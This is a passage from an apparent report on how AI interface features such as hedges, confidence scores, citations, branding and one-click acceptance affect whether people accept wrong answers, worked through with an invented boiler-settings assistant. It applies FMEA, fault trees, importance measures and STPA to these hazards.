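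This mechanism is plausible, but none of the experiments above varied the precision of a number while keeping the rest of the answer the same. Removing precise numbers would not help, because setting a boiler requires a specific value. It seems better to show the conditions under which a number applies, such as the gas type and the burner.

A confidence score is a more direct claim about reliability. A display of "95% sure" is useful if the assistant is right about 95% of the time on that type of question, and misleading if it is right 70% of the time.

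Showing uncertainty can reduce trust in AI output. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with 4,927 people representative of American adults, using Google's summaries on nine public issues. Some participants saw the model's low-confidence passages highlighted in orange, and others also saw its high-confidence passages in green. Both versions reduced trust and willingness to share the answer. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the stated confidence is high or low. That conclusion is too broad, because no group saw only green highlighting, so the orange passages may have caused the whole reduction.

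*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of dividing up an answer to show uncertainty. People who saw an uncertainty rating for each token (a word or part of a word) agreed with the AI more, and were more confident in their own final answers, than people who saw ratings for the relations an answer asserted. A display with many small uncertainty marks might therefore look thorough without making users doubt the answer much.

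There is better evidence that hedged wording reduces acceptance of errors. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, first-person hedges lowered acceptance of wrong medical answers from 67% to 52%. Participants' belief that the system was trustworthy hardly changed (3.90 out of 5 without hedges and 3.86 with them), so a questionnaire about trust would not have shown the benefit. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar result for advice about moves on a board, where hedging cut acceptance of wrong moves by 20.7 percentage points, although this only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Decisions also improved when the board was visible, even though the AI seemed no less confident, so the quality of decisions is partly separate from how confident the AI appears.

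Hedging may also lead people to reject good advice. On questions that the AI answered correctly, participants were right 83% of the time when it used impersonal hedges and 95% of the time when it did not hedge. The researchers assigned hedges without regard to whether the AI's answers were right, so a real system should do better if it hedges mostly when it is wrong.

Models do have some information that could make this possible. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the models' internal probabilities for their answers distinguished right from wrong fairly well, scoring about 0.75 to 0.78 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. When the researchers selected cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers more accurately. However, their own final answers to the multiple-choice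 questions did not improve, probably because most of them did not know enough to find better ones. A hedge is likely to prevent more errors if the engineer can also check the answer in a manual.

### Citations and legitimacy laundering

A citation can increase trust even if nobody reads the source. In Li and Aral's experiment, references and links increased people's trust in AI summaries and their willingness to share them. Invented and broken references had the same effect as valid ones. The experiment did not measure whether people accepted particular errors. The effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics, which did not include vaccines or healthcare.

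Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot any ten questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had no citations, one or five. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. Some participants saw random citations taken from other people's questions, and they trusted those answers less than answers with relevant citations.

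This seems to conflict with Li and Aral's finding about invalid references. The results may differ because readers can immediately notice a web address on an unrelated subject, but have to open a plausible link to discover that it is dead.

Ding and colleagues' participants rarely checked citations. They moved the mouse over one, which revealed its address, for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. Even this is a loose measure of checking, since it does not require opening the source. Checking a random citation apparently removed its trust advantage. Answers with random citations that participants checked had an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

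Good sources can still help people reject wrong answers, Kim and colleagues found. The sources in their study were real, relevant and mostly accurate. When the assistant was wrong, 63% of participants who opened a source still accepted its answer, compared with 76% of those who had sources but did not open any. Participants chose whether to open a source, so those who did may have been more careful. Even if opening a source caused the whole difference, most people who opened one still accepted the wrong answer. They may not have found the relevant passage, or may have read it quickly and assumed that it supported the answer.

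Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "legitimacy laundering" for a related problem, in which retrieved documents lend authority to an answer even though the cited passages do not justify its conclusion. Suppose the boiler assistant gives a figure of 17 millibars and cites page 42 of the maker's genuine, current manual, but that page lists 17 millibars for a different burner. An automatic check for broken or invented references would find nothing wrong. Only someone who compared the passage with the question would discover that the manual does not support the answer.

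Kasneci and Kasneci offer no new data on how often this happens, but there is some evidence that such citations would be persuasive. In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, physicians usually gave up a correct answer when they thought a source supported the assistant's wrong one. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), a study of fact-checking, people's average confidence in their wrong judgements was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they had help, and it was higher with retrieved passages than with a model's explanation alone. Retrieval may therefore make people more confident in their mistakes as well as in their correct judgements.

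In *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, Petrova (2026) reports an analysis that found about one in nine claims in the summaries lacked support from the cited sources. If every summary made five claims, each with an independent one-in-nine chance of lacking support, about 45% of summaries would contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − (8/9)⁵ ≈ 0.45). The true share could be lower, because unsupported claims may cluster in the same summaries. An unsupported claim may still be true, but its citation gives the reader no good reason to believe it.

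### Human manner, branding and one-click acceptance

Some cues come from the way a system presents itself, not from the content of a particular answer. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, reviewed 27 articles on harmful designs. They selected 17 from a database search that returned 295 records and found the other 10 by other means. They sorted the designs into four groups:

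- "Traditional" dark patterns steer people towards choices they would not otherwise make, for example by hiding a privacy setting.
- Anthropomorphic designs give a system human features, such as a face, a voice or emotional language.
- Designs that affect explanation and transparency include missing explanations, selective highlighting and details that users can find only deep in a menu.
- Seamless designs remove pauses in which people might think, as autoplay and infinite scrolling do.

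The review is a helpful list of things to look for, but it doesn't show that each of them makes people accept wrong answers. Its search terms included "dark pattern" and "deceptive interface", so it could easily have missed studies of ordinary over-reliance. Twelve of the articles are about recommendation systems, such as video feeds, and only two are about decision support.

Human-like features can make people rely more on an AI system because they may trust it as they would a helpful person. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia describe work by Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which people viewed and interacted with the same AI system differently depending on whether it was introduced as well-meaning, neutral or ill-meaning.

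The word "I" has a less predictable effect. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, first-person hedges did not make the system seem more human than impersonal hedges did, but they led participants to accept fewer errors. The researchers warn that first-person expressions of confidence might be more persuasive too. Participants who saw first-person hedges were also less keen to use the system, so a company that wants to keep its users has a reason to avoid the wording that best protects them.

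Official branding, such as a hospital's logo or the maker's colours, suggests that an organisation has checked the content. *MedEasy* (2026), a study of simulated patients for medical training, found that the system's clinical look often shaped people's first impressions. One participant said it "felt more like a hospital system". Another found it "quite standard" at first but still wanted to see whether the later examinations and tests matched.

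A missing option can seem authoritative too. A third participant could not find a particular medicine in the list and did not know whether the system had left it out or they had made a mistake. These comments come from interviews, so they do not show that branding leads users to accept more errors.

Labels can also lower trust. Li and Aral presented the same information to some people as AI output and to others as ordinary search results, and people trusted it less when they believed AI had produced it. This effect was weaker in one of their robustness checks. The AI label made no difference to clinicians in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues. Branding helps when it is true, for instance if the boiler maker's logo appears only on settings that its staff have verified.

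Ratings from other users can also affect how much people trust an answer. Li and Aral told some participants that between 65% and 95% of users had found an answer helpful, and others that only 5% to 35% had. The percentages were random, yet participants trusted answers less when the ratings were low.

One-click acceptance lets a user act on a suggestion without opening the evidence or entering the figure by hand. The main argument against it comes from the review by Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, who say that seamless designs encourage automatic behaviour instead of reflection. That research mostly deals with scrolling and watching videos, so applying it to a button that accepts a boiler setting is an inference. A single click also prevents copying mistakes, such as an engineer typing 21 instead of 12.

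Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia also propose a model of how acceptance could affect later answers. The model, Design-Enhanced Control of AI systems (DECAI), is based on control theory, the study of systems that adjust themselves using feedback. In a heating system, a thermostat controls a heater, the heater warms the room, and a sensor sends the new temperature to the thermostat. In DECAI, the AI corresponds to the thermostat and the user to the room. The interface acts as both heater and sensor because it presents the AI's output and records the user's response.

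These roles may seem the wrong way round, since the engineer is supposed to be in charge of the assistant. The model's creators say that they mean the AI and the user to work together, not that the AI should control the user. In simplified form, their feedback loop is:

next output = f(current output, α × recorded response)

Here f is whatever process the AI uses to update its output, and α is how strongly the recorded response affects that update. If α is zero, the engineer's clicks do not change later answers, but if it is large, one mistaken acceptance could affect other people.

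For example, an "Accept" button records that the engineer clicked, but not whether 17 millibars was right. If the assistant learns from clicks, it may become more likely to give the same figure to the next engineer. If the boiler breaks down a month later, the system may never receive that information. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia use the model to produce hypotheses like this one and recommend experiments to test them. About a quarter of the articles they reviewed discussed long-term effects, and those did so only briefly.

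### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are AI-generated summaries that Google shows at the top of its search results. In January 2026, The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* reported that some of them contained false or misleading health information. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* explains that this is the opposite of what doctors should recommend, and could reduce a patient's chances of tolerating chemotherapy or surgery. A search for the normal ranges of liver blood tests produced many numbers without accounting for differences such as sex and ethnicity.

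Google disputed the findings and called AI Overviews "helpful" and "reliable". Gregory's *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (2026) reported that the company nevertheless removed some of the summaries. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* quotes no admission of a particular error. A spokesperson said Google does not comment on individual removals but acts when summaries lack context or fall short of its policies.

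Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that Google removed the summaries for specific phrases, not for health searches as a whole, and IBTimes UK notes that slightly reworded searches could still trigger a summary. Blocking a phrase removes one route to the hazard but leaves the component that produced the summary unchanged.

The liver summary omitted facts that a patient needs to interpret a test result. A person with serious liver disease might see their own number inside the displayed range and wrongly conclude that they were healthy. Because the error was in the content, the summary would have been just as misleading on the tenth page of search results.

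The summary's position at the top of the page may have exposed more people to the error and made them less likely to read further. Its precise numbers may also have made it more convincing. But the Guardian's investigation was not designed to separate these effects. To measure the effect of placement, a researcher could give two groups the same test result and faulty summary, and compare how many people in each group misread the result. One group would see the summary at the top of the page, and the other would see it below several hospital websites.

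The reporting shows that dangerous answers appeared and that experts thought they could cause harm. It does not show how many people saw, believed or acted on those answers, or became ill as a result. AI summaries were common, however. Li and Aral found them for 51% of the non-Covid health queries they tested across seven countries, although the queries came from research datasets and may not match what people usually search for.

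People may have been hurt without their injuries being documented. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI health guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. In November 2026, Liver UK (2026) and other charities asked the British government for safety standards and monitoring of how AI-generated health information affects patients. Monitoring would help show whether patients are being harmed, which further examples of bad summaries cannot do.

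*German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, June 2026) reports a ruling on the content of these summaries. Liability for a false answer may encourage Google to correct it, but doesn't show how much the answer's position contributed to any harm.

### A checklist for inspecting an interface

Teams can use the table below to inspect any screen that could contribute to serious harm. A dash means that none of the experiments above directly tested the feature's effect. These features still deserve attention, but teams should treat their effects as hypotheses to test with their own users.

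| Feature | What to inspect | Effect on trust or confidence | Effect on acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent position | Whether the answer appears above information that could contradict it | – | – |
| Single fluent answer | Whether the screen hides disagreement between sources | – | Partial evidence: seeing AI answers raised errors, but nobody compared one answer with several |
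| Precise numbers | Whether each figure appears with its units and conditions | – | – |
| Confidence scores and hedges | Whether stated confidence matches measured accuracy on that type of question | Orange highlighting lowered trust | Hedged wording reduced it |
| Citations | Whether the cited passage supports the exact claim | Raised trust, even when invalid in one experiment | Real, relevant sources reduced it; misleading ones lack a direct test |
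| Explanations | Whether they include a fact the user can check | Raised confidence | Raised it slightly; contradictions reduced it |
| Length | Whether the extra text helps the user find errors | Raised confidence | – |
| Human-like manner | Whether first-person wording expresses confidence or doubt | Mixed | First-person doubt reduced it |
| Official branding | Whether the named organisation has checked the content | Interviews only | – |
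| Ratings from other users | Whether the raters could tell if an answer was right | Low ratings reduced trust compared with high ones | – |
| One-click acceptance | Whether users can act without seeing the evidence, and whether the system learns from their clicks | – | – |

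## How a minor error becomes a serious harm

A wrong pressure setting injures someone only if the engineer misses the mistake, acts on it, and nothing else prevents the accident. Multiplying these probabilities together gives an estimate of the harm an application will do:

expected serious harms = answers acted on × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × share of uncaught errors that do serious harm

"Answers acted on" means answers that an engineer would follow unless something looked wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers ask the boiler assistant for 10,000 settings a year. It gets 2% wrong, engineers catch 90% of the errors, and 5% of the uncaught errors do serious harm. An event tree follows the answers forward and divides them at each step (fault trees work backwards from the accident):

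- The 10,000 answers divide into 9,800 right ones and 200 wrong ones.
- The 200 wrong answers divide into 180 that engineers catch and 20 that they miss.
- The 20 missed errors divide into 19 that do little or no damage and 1 that does serious harm.

If a new screen halves the catch rate to 45%, engineers miss 110 errors and the expected number of serious harms rises to 5.5. The harm grows more than fivefold because it depends on the share of errors that engineers miss, which rises from 10% to 55%.

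Because these are averages, a small company may not see the difference, so waiting for accidents is a poor way to compare the two screens. With 1,000 answers a year, the chance of a year without serious harm is about 90% with the first screen and 58% with the second.

The last factor depends on what happens after the error. A setting of 17 millibars instead of 12 may do no damage if the boiler has a working relief valve, but could kill someone if it doesn't. Kasneci and Kasneci call it "action amplification" when an AI system's ability to use tools turns small errors into consequential actions. If the boiler assistant set the pressure itself, without an engineer checking the figure first, the catch rate would be zero and the same 200 errors would cause 10 serious harms.

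### When a better model does more harm

Suppose the developer installs a better model that halves the error rate to 1%. Engineers notice the improvement and check less, so the catch rate falls from 90% to 70%. The assistant now makes 100 errors instead of 200, but engineers miss 30 of them instead of 20, and serious harms rise from 1 to 1.5.

If the other factors stay the same, a new model reduces harm only when:

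new error rate × new miss rate < old error rate × old miss rate

If no more errors are to go uncaught than before, the miss rate (1 minus the catch rate) can grow by no more than the factor by which errors shrink. When errors halve, the miss rate can double from 10% to 20%, so the break-even catch rate is 80%.

A more accurate model can still lead to more missed errors if engineers check it less, but only if it makes more errors than they missed before. If the old model made 200 errors and engineers caught 45% of them, they missed 110, so a new model that makes 100 is safer even if they stop checking. If they caught 90%, they missed 20, so the new model would have to make fewer than 20 errors to be safer without checking. The danger is greatest when engineers checked the old model well and the new one is only moderately better.

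The number of answers can change too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half (3 × ½ = 1.5).

In theory, we should expect people to check less as a model improves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who keeps checking as long as another minute of checking saves more than a minute of later trouble. In one example, finding an error that is present takes an average of 5 minutes, fixing it takes 10 and dealing with one that gets through takes 600. The worker should stop when the chance that an error remains falls to 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. This stopping point does not depend on the model's error rate, so a worker using a better model reaches it with less checking.

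For the boiler assistant, this means engineers would let through about 85 errors in 10,000 answers with either model, because their catch rate would fall from 58% to 15% as the model's error rate fell from 2% to 1%. In Lijo's words, the better model makes the work "faster, not cleaner". Quality improves only when the model's error rate falls below 0.85%, where checking is no longer worth the effort.

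A worker with accurate beliefs therefore breaks even. Over-trust makes the result worse, because a worker who underestimates the error rate stops checking too soon. Lijo tested this by having AI reviewers check financial summaries against company filings. When 30% of the drafts contained an error and the reviewers knew this, no errors got through. When he told them the rate was 3%, 22.5% of the summaries still contained a wrong figure after review. The reviewers corrected every error they looked up, so the whole effect came from their checking less. The experiment used one AI model with explicit costs in its instructions, so it is not direct evidence about people.

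Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion by modeling a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among projects. If the worker judges the AI accurately, a better AI always increases the number of successful projects. If the worker overestimates the AI enough, a better AI can reduce that number, even below what the worker would achieve alone.

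The table applies their equations to an invented case. The worker has 100 hours, each project takes an hour to set up, and the AI gets 26% of projects right without help.

| Situation | Projects attempted | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 47 | 32 | 15 |
| With AI, judged accurately | 59 | 37 | 22 |
| With AI, believed to be right 50% of the time | 100 | 26 | 74 |

The over-trusting worker stops reviewing and has the fewest successes. But failures rise even when the worker judges the AI accurately, because a failed project in this model loses the worker only the time spent on it. That assumption may be reasonable for marketing copy. If a gas boiler company rewarded engineers only for the number of jobs they finished, judging the AI accurately would not be enough to prevent more harm.

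Paying people to stay alert also becomes more expensive as the AI makes fewer errors. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) reports that Bastani and Cachon showed that when pay depends on accuracy, the payment needed to keep people checking is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate, so halving the errors roughly doubles the payment. People may also lose the ability to check. In a model of skill loss, *The Institutional Window* (2026) finds that a more reliable AI gives people fewer failures to learn from, so they must handle more cases themselves to stay competent.

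### Comparing the model with the interface

Reliability engineers use importance measures to judge how much each part of a system contributes to the risk of an accident. Haugen and Rausand describe several in *Importance of Basic Events*. Birnbaum importance, which Zygmunt Birnbaum proposed in 1969, is the probability of an accident if a part has failed, minus the probability if it works. Risk achievement worth is the probability if the part has failed, divided by the current probability. Improvement potential is the current probability minus the probability if the part could never fail.

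For the boiler assistant, the model fails when it gives a wrong answer. The interface fails, for this purpose, when the engineer misses an error, although training and time pressure also affect that. With the original figures, serious harms per 10,000 answers are:

| Measure | Model | Interface |
|---|---|---|
| Harms if the part always fails | 50 | 10 |
| Harms if it never fails | 0 | 0 |
| Birnbaum importance | 50 | 10 |
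| Risk achievement worth (current harms = 1) | 50 | 10 |
| Improvement potential | 1 | 1 |

Expressed per answer, the Birnbaum importance is 0.005 for the model and 0.001 for the interface.

The model seems five times as important as the interface on two measures and no more important on the third, because the formula is a product. A part's Birnbaum importance is the product of all the other factors, so it does not depend on how often the part itself fails, which Haugen and Rausand note may be a weakness. The model ranks first because it is currently more reliable, failing 2% of the time against the interface's 10%, so its total failure would increase the risk more. If the catch rate drops to 45%, the interface's risk achievement worth falls from 10 to 1.8, even though the interface has become more dangerous.

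The two parts have equal improvement potential because perfecting either one would prevent all the harm. Halving either the error rate or the miss rate would also halve the harm. The one serious accident a year needs both a wrong answer and a missed check, so there is no correct way to assign each part a share of it.

The measures are still useful if a team knows what decision it is making. In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) recommended risk achievement worth for deciding which features most need to be kept reliable, and risk reduction worth for deciding what to improve. Risk reduction worth divides the current risk by what the risk would be if the part were perfect. The model and the interface again score the same on that measure.

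The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has been cautious about relying on any one measure of importance. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), it called the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary" and warned that a group of components can be significant when none of them is significant alone. This could happen if the boiler assistant's retrieval, units and edition dates each caused a few errors.

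A team could compare the worst versions it might plausibly release rather than total failure, which is unrealistic for AI because nobody would keep using a model that was always wrong. If a bad update could raise the error rate to 4%, harms would double to 2. If a bad redesign could lower the catch rate to 45%, harms would rise to 5.5, and the interface would now rank first. To decide what to spend money on, the team should compare how much harm each realistic improvement would prevent per pound.

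All these measures change one factor while holding the others constant. The model's Birnbaum importance implies that halving its errors would prevent 0.5 serious harms a year. In the earlier example, halving the errors instead added 0.5 serious harms a year, because people checked less.

### When reviewers reject correct answers

So far the calculation treats every catch as a pure gain. But reviewers also reject right answers, and that can do harm too. If rejecting a wrong answer does no harm, review reduces total harm when:

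error rate × catch rate × harm from a wrong answer > (1 − error rate) × wrongful rejection rate × harm from rejecting a right answer

Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and engineers reviewing them catch 90% of the wrong answers but also reject 5% of the right ones. They then catch 180 wrong answers and reject 490 right ones. Review is therefore worthwhile only if following a wrong answer does, on average, more than about 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (490 ÷ 180). The cost of the engineers' time raises this threshold.

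The harm from a wrongful rejection depends on what the engineer does next. If they phone the manufacturer, the only harm is a delay. But suppose 10% of wrongful rejections lead the engineer to choose a wrong setting from memory, and 5% of those wrong settings do serious harm. The 490 wrongful rejections then cause about 2.5 serious harms, and the errors that review misses cause 1. Without review there would be 10 serious harms, so review is worth having.

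If the model made only 20 errors in 10,000 answers, the same review would do more harm than good. Without review, there would be 1 serious harm. Review would prevent 0.9 serious harms but cause about 2.5 by rejecting correct answers. It might be better to limit review to the most dangerous settings, or to require engineers to consult the manual before replacing an answer, than to abolish it.

The number of correct settings rejected depends on how often reviewers' rejections are justified. In the boiler example, only 27% of the rejected answers are wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checking US food-assistance payments, assumes that 80% of the cases AI flags contain real errors. At that rate, the boiler reviewers would reject 45 correct settings to catch 180 errors.

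People may be more likely to reject good advice from an algorithm when the decision is serious. Qi and Wang cite an experiment by Filiz and colleagues in which 71% of participants chose an algorithm's guidance for less serious decisions and 51% did so for more serious ones. Some of that caution may be sensible, but a team should not assume that people reject good advice only when little is at stake.

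False alarms can lead to missed hazards, though some researchers consider them a minor problem. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) calls a false positive "an operational friction" and a missed hazard "a systemic catastrophe", which is often right for a single alarm in a laboratory. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes how false alarms can cause people to miss hazards. Making a tool more sensitive usually produces more false prompts. People spend time and attention on these, and may then fail to finish searching for real problems. A warning filter that raises the catch rate for one type of error could therefore lower it for another.

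### Plausible, coinciding and shared errors

An average catch rate can hide large differences between types of error. Suppose 160 of the assistant's 200 errors are obvious and engineers catch them all. The other 40 are plausible, and engineers catch half of them. The overall catch rate is 90%, but all 20 missed errors are plausible.

If the new model eliminates 100 of the obvious errors and none of the plausible ones, engineers catch 80 of the remaining 100. The catch rate has fallen to 80%, although engineers check just as carefully and the same 20 errors get through. If engineers also become less careful and catch only a quarter of the plausible errors, the rate falls to 70% and 30 get through. A falling catch rate therefore doesn't prove complacency. To know whether harm is rising, a team needs to count the uncaught errors of each type.

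Current models make serious errors that look plausible. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult medical cases. In the cases they failed, the systems never expressed uncertainty, asked for better images or declined to answer.

The AI and the person may also tend to fail on the same cases, so an analyst cannot safely multiply their separately measured failure rates. In Radpour's example, a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%, and he multiplies these to get a joint failure rate of 6%. He acknowledges that this works only if the errors are largely uncorrelated.

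According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), two checkers cannot both fail more often than the better one fails. Unless their errors tend to fall on different cases, they both fail at least as often as the product of their failure rates. In Radpour's example, the joint failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 20%, and at 20% the AI adds no protection.

Several studies suggest that the true figure is often above the product:

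- *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that breast lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI. It recommends recording both parties' errors on the same cases.
- *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model got 76 wrong, and people who saw its answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not.
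- *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people and four AI models at detecting fake legal evidence. The correlation between being right on the same images was 0.66 to 0.84 for pairs of models, and 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model.

The last result suggests that a person is a more independent checker than a second AI model, though not a fully independent one. For example, an unusual boiler might well confuse the assistant and also take up the attention the engineer needs to check its answer.

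Many users may also receive the same error. Suppose the assistant is right about every boiler in 49 years out of 50, but in the remaining year a faulty update makes all 10,000 answers wrong. The error rate still averages 2% and, with a 90% catch rate, serious harms still average one a year, but all 50 happen in the same year. A company that can cope with one accident a year might not survive 50 at once, and its customers might lose trust in gas engineers.

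Using several AI products may not spread the risk much. All seven systems in *ClinEdge* failed 11 of the 32 cases, and on one hip X-ray they all missed the same second fracture. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* calls the equivalent problem in hardware a common cause failure.

One advantage of a shared error is that a single engineer who notices it can protect everyone else. If 200 engineers receive the same wrong setting and each has a 10% chance of spotting it, at least one almost certainly will. The others benefit only if that engineer can report the error easily and the company corrects it before they act on the answer.

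## Methods for tracing hazards to components

An estimate of expected harm can only include errors that somebody has thought of. Safety engineers have three well-known methods for finding errors before an accident happens. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) traces the effects of a component failure, and a fault tree traces an accident back to its possible causes. Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find unsafe decisions, including ones that people make while every component is working.

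### FMEA

In an FMEA, analysts take the components one at a time, list the ways each could fail and write down what would follow. Every failure mode gets a row on a worksheet. An invented row for the boiler assistant's retrieval component might look like this:

| Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing check | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
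| Returns a manual that the maker has replaced | The answer gives a pressure above the safe limit | Nobody deleted the old file | The engineer may think the figure looks odd | 9 | 4 | 8 | 288 |

Severity, occurrence and detection are ranks from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. A detection rank of 10 means that existing checks would almost never catch the failure in time. Multiplying the three ranks gives the risk priority number, here 9 × 4 × 8 = 288. Teams traditionally deal with the failures with the highest numbers first.

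The team can account for the interface's effect in the worksheet's detection rank. If the screen displayed the manual's edition date, and tests showed that engineers noticed it, the team might lower the rank from 8 to 3. The risk priority number would then fall to 108.

The multiplication is hard to justify, though. The ranks only put failures in order, so a severity of 9 is not three times as bad as a severity of 3. Suppose the assistant gets the total wrong on nearly every invoice and nobody notices. With severity 3, occurrence 10 and detection 10, this failure scores 300, more than a pressure setting that could kill someone. The ranks can also hide large differences in frequency. If each step in the occurrence rank stands for ten times as many failures, moving retrieval from 4 to 5 means ten times as many outdated manuals, but the risk priority number rises by only a quarter, to 360.

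A simple remedy is to sort the rows by severity and use the other ranks only to order rows of equal severity. The car industry moved in this direction in 2019, when American and German industry bodies published a joint handbook that replaced the number with a table giving severity the most weight.

Sorting a table of failures does not help with failures that matter only in combination. An old manual and a missing edition date may each look minor in separate rows. A screen that works as designed may have no row, because it has not failed.

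*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) lists failure modes for each point where information passes between a person and an AI system. In its invented example, an AI system recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. The recommendation might change too often, make no sense to the controller or take too long to understand. The analyst then traces each failure to its possible effects and causes. A controller who repeatedly cannot understand the recommendations may start to ignore them, or may follow them anyway. The cause might be unusual data, or a system that reorders the whole sequence after a small change in its input.

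They also suggest questions that suit AI better than asking how a part might break, such as whether the system gives the same answer when someone repeats a question, and how it reports its confidence. If the boiler assistant answers 12 millibars in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, that is a failure mode even though nothing has broken. However, a controller would probably notice the failures in their published example. An analyst should also add a row for wrong recommendations that the system gives clearly and consistently.

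### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

To build a fault tree, analysts write the hazard at the top and ask what could directly cause it. They join the causes with an AND gate if all of them must happen, or an OR gate if any one is enough. They repeat this for each cause until every branch ends in a "basic event" that needs no further explanation.

Suppose the hazard is that an engineer following the boiler assistant sets the pressure too high, and the tree has four basic events with invented probabilities:

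- A: Retrieval returns a replaced manual with a higher setting (1% of answers).
- B: The model swaps two values and gives the higher one (1%).
- C: The engineer does not compare the answer with the current manual (10%).
- D: The current manual itself has a misprint (0.01%).

The tree is then D OR (C AND (A OR B)). The misprint (D) can cause the hazard by itself because the assistant quotes it and the engineer's check confirms it.

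A cut set is any combination of basic events that is enough to cause the hazard. It is minimal if removing any one event from it would prevent the hazard. The minimal cut sets here are {D}, {A, C} and {B, C}. {A, B, C} is also a cut set, but it is not minimal because A and C alone are enough.

If the events are independent, adding the probabilities of the minimal cut sets gives roughly 0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.0021, or 21 dangerous settings in 10,000 answers. This sum is slightly too high because it double-counts answers where more than one cut set occurs. The missed check contributes to 20 of the 21. The misprint contributes only one, but it deserves attention because no other safeguard would stop it. Importance measures can rank the events more formally.

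The screen does not appear in this tree, although it may affect the probability of C more than anything else. If a more authoritative layout raised that probability from 10% to 50%, the total would rise to 101 in 10,000. An analyst could add the screen by breaking C down into causes, such as "nothing on the screen suggests checking". But analysts who are looking for faults may not think of a screen that works as designed as a cause of an accident.

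### STPA and the user who accepts an answer

STPA represents a system as a set of controllers, each of which acts on something and gets feedback from it. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. The engineer controls the boiler by turning a valve, for instance, and gets feedback from a gauge. The method has four steps:

1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundary of the system.
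2. They draw the control structure, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up.
3. They go through the control actions and work out when each would lead to a hazard. These are the unsafe control actions.
4. They work out why a controller might act that way. The explanations, called loss scenarios, lead to safety requirements.

In the third step, analysts check each action for four types of problem. The table shows how these apply when an engineer accepts a setting from the boiler assistant.

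| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not act | The engineer rejects a correct setting and leaves the boiler at a dangerous one |
| The controller acts when it is unsafe | The engineer accepts a setting from a replaced manual |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The engineer accepts a setting before finding out which burner is fitted |
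| The action lasts too long or stops too soon | The engineer goes on using last year's accepted setting after the maker has changed it |

The last type applies only to actions that continue over time. A single click has no duration, so the example treats acceptance as lasting until the engineer looks up the setting again.

To explain why the engineer accepts the outdated setting, the analyst examines the engineer's beliefs about the system. These beliefs make up the engineer's process model, which is called a mental model when it belongs to a person. Over-trust is a false belief within this model, such as "the assistant always uses the current manual". Rismani and colleagues consider such mismatches between belief and reality characteristic of AI, because people without specialist training increasingly use it and may not know its limits.

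*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four things a controller needs: a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the process and a model of it. The engineer has a goal and can act by using the valve. But the screen does not show the manual's edition date, so the engineer cannot see that the manual is out of date, and nothing corrects the false belief. The analysis therefore leads to a requirement that the screen show the edition date, even though the screen has not malfunctioned. This is more useful than concluding that the engineer was careless, because a designer can add the date.

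An engineer may over-rely on an answer even while doubting it, because checking it takes too long. The fault then lies in how the engineer decides rather than in a false belief, so an edition date may not help. STPA analysts can record this as a separate loss scenario, with a requirement that engineers carry the manual or have time to fetch it.

The control diagram can also show who is in charge in practice. Rismani and colleagues drew two versions for a hospital warning system. In one, physicians may ignore the system's alarms, so the physician is at the top and the alarms are feedback. In the other, the hospital requires physicians to follow the alarms, so the system is above the physician. A heating company that disciplines engineers for departing from the assistant's settings has similarly moved the assistant above the engineers, even if its manual tells them to use their professional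 judgement.

### The Therac-25 accidents

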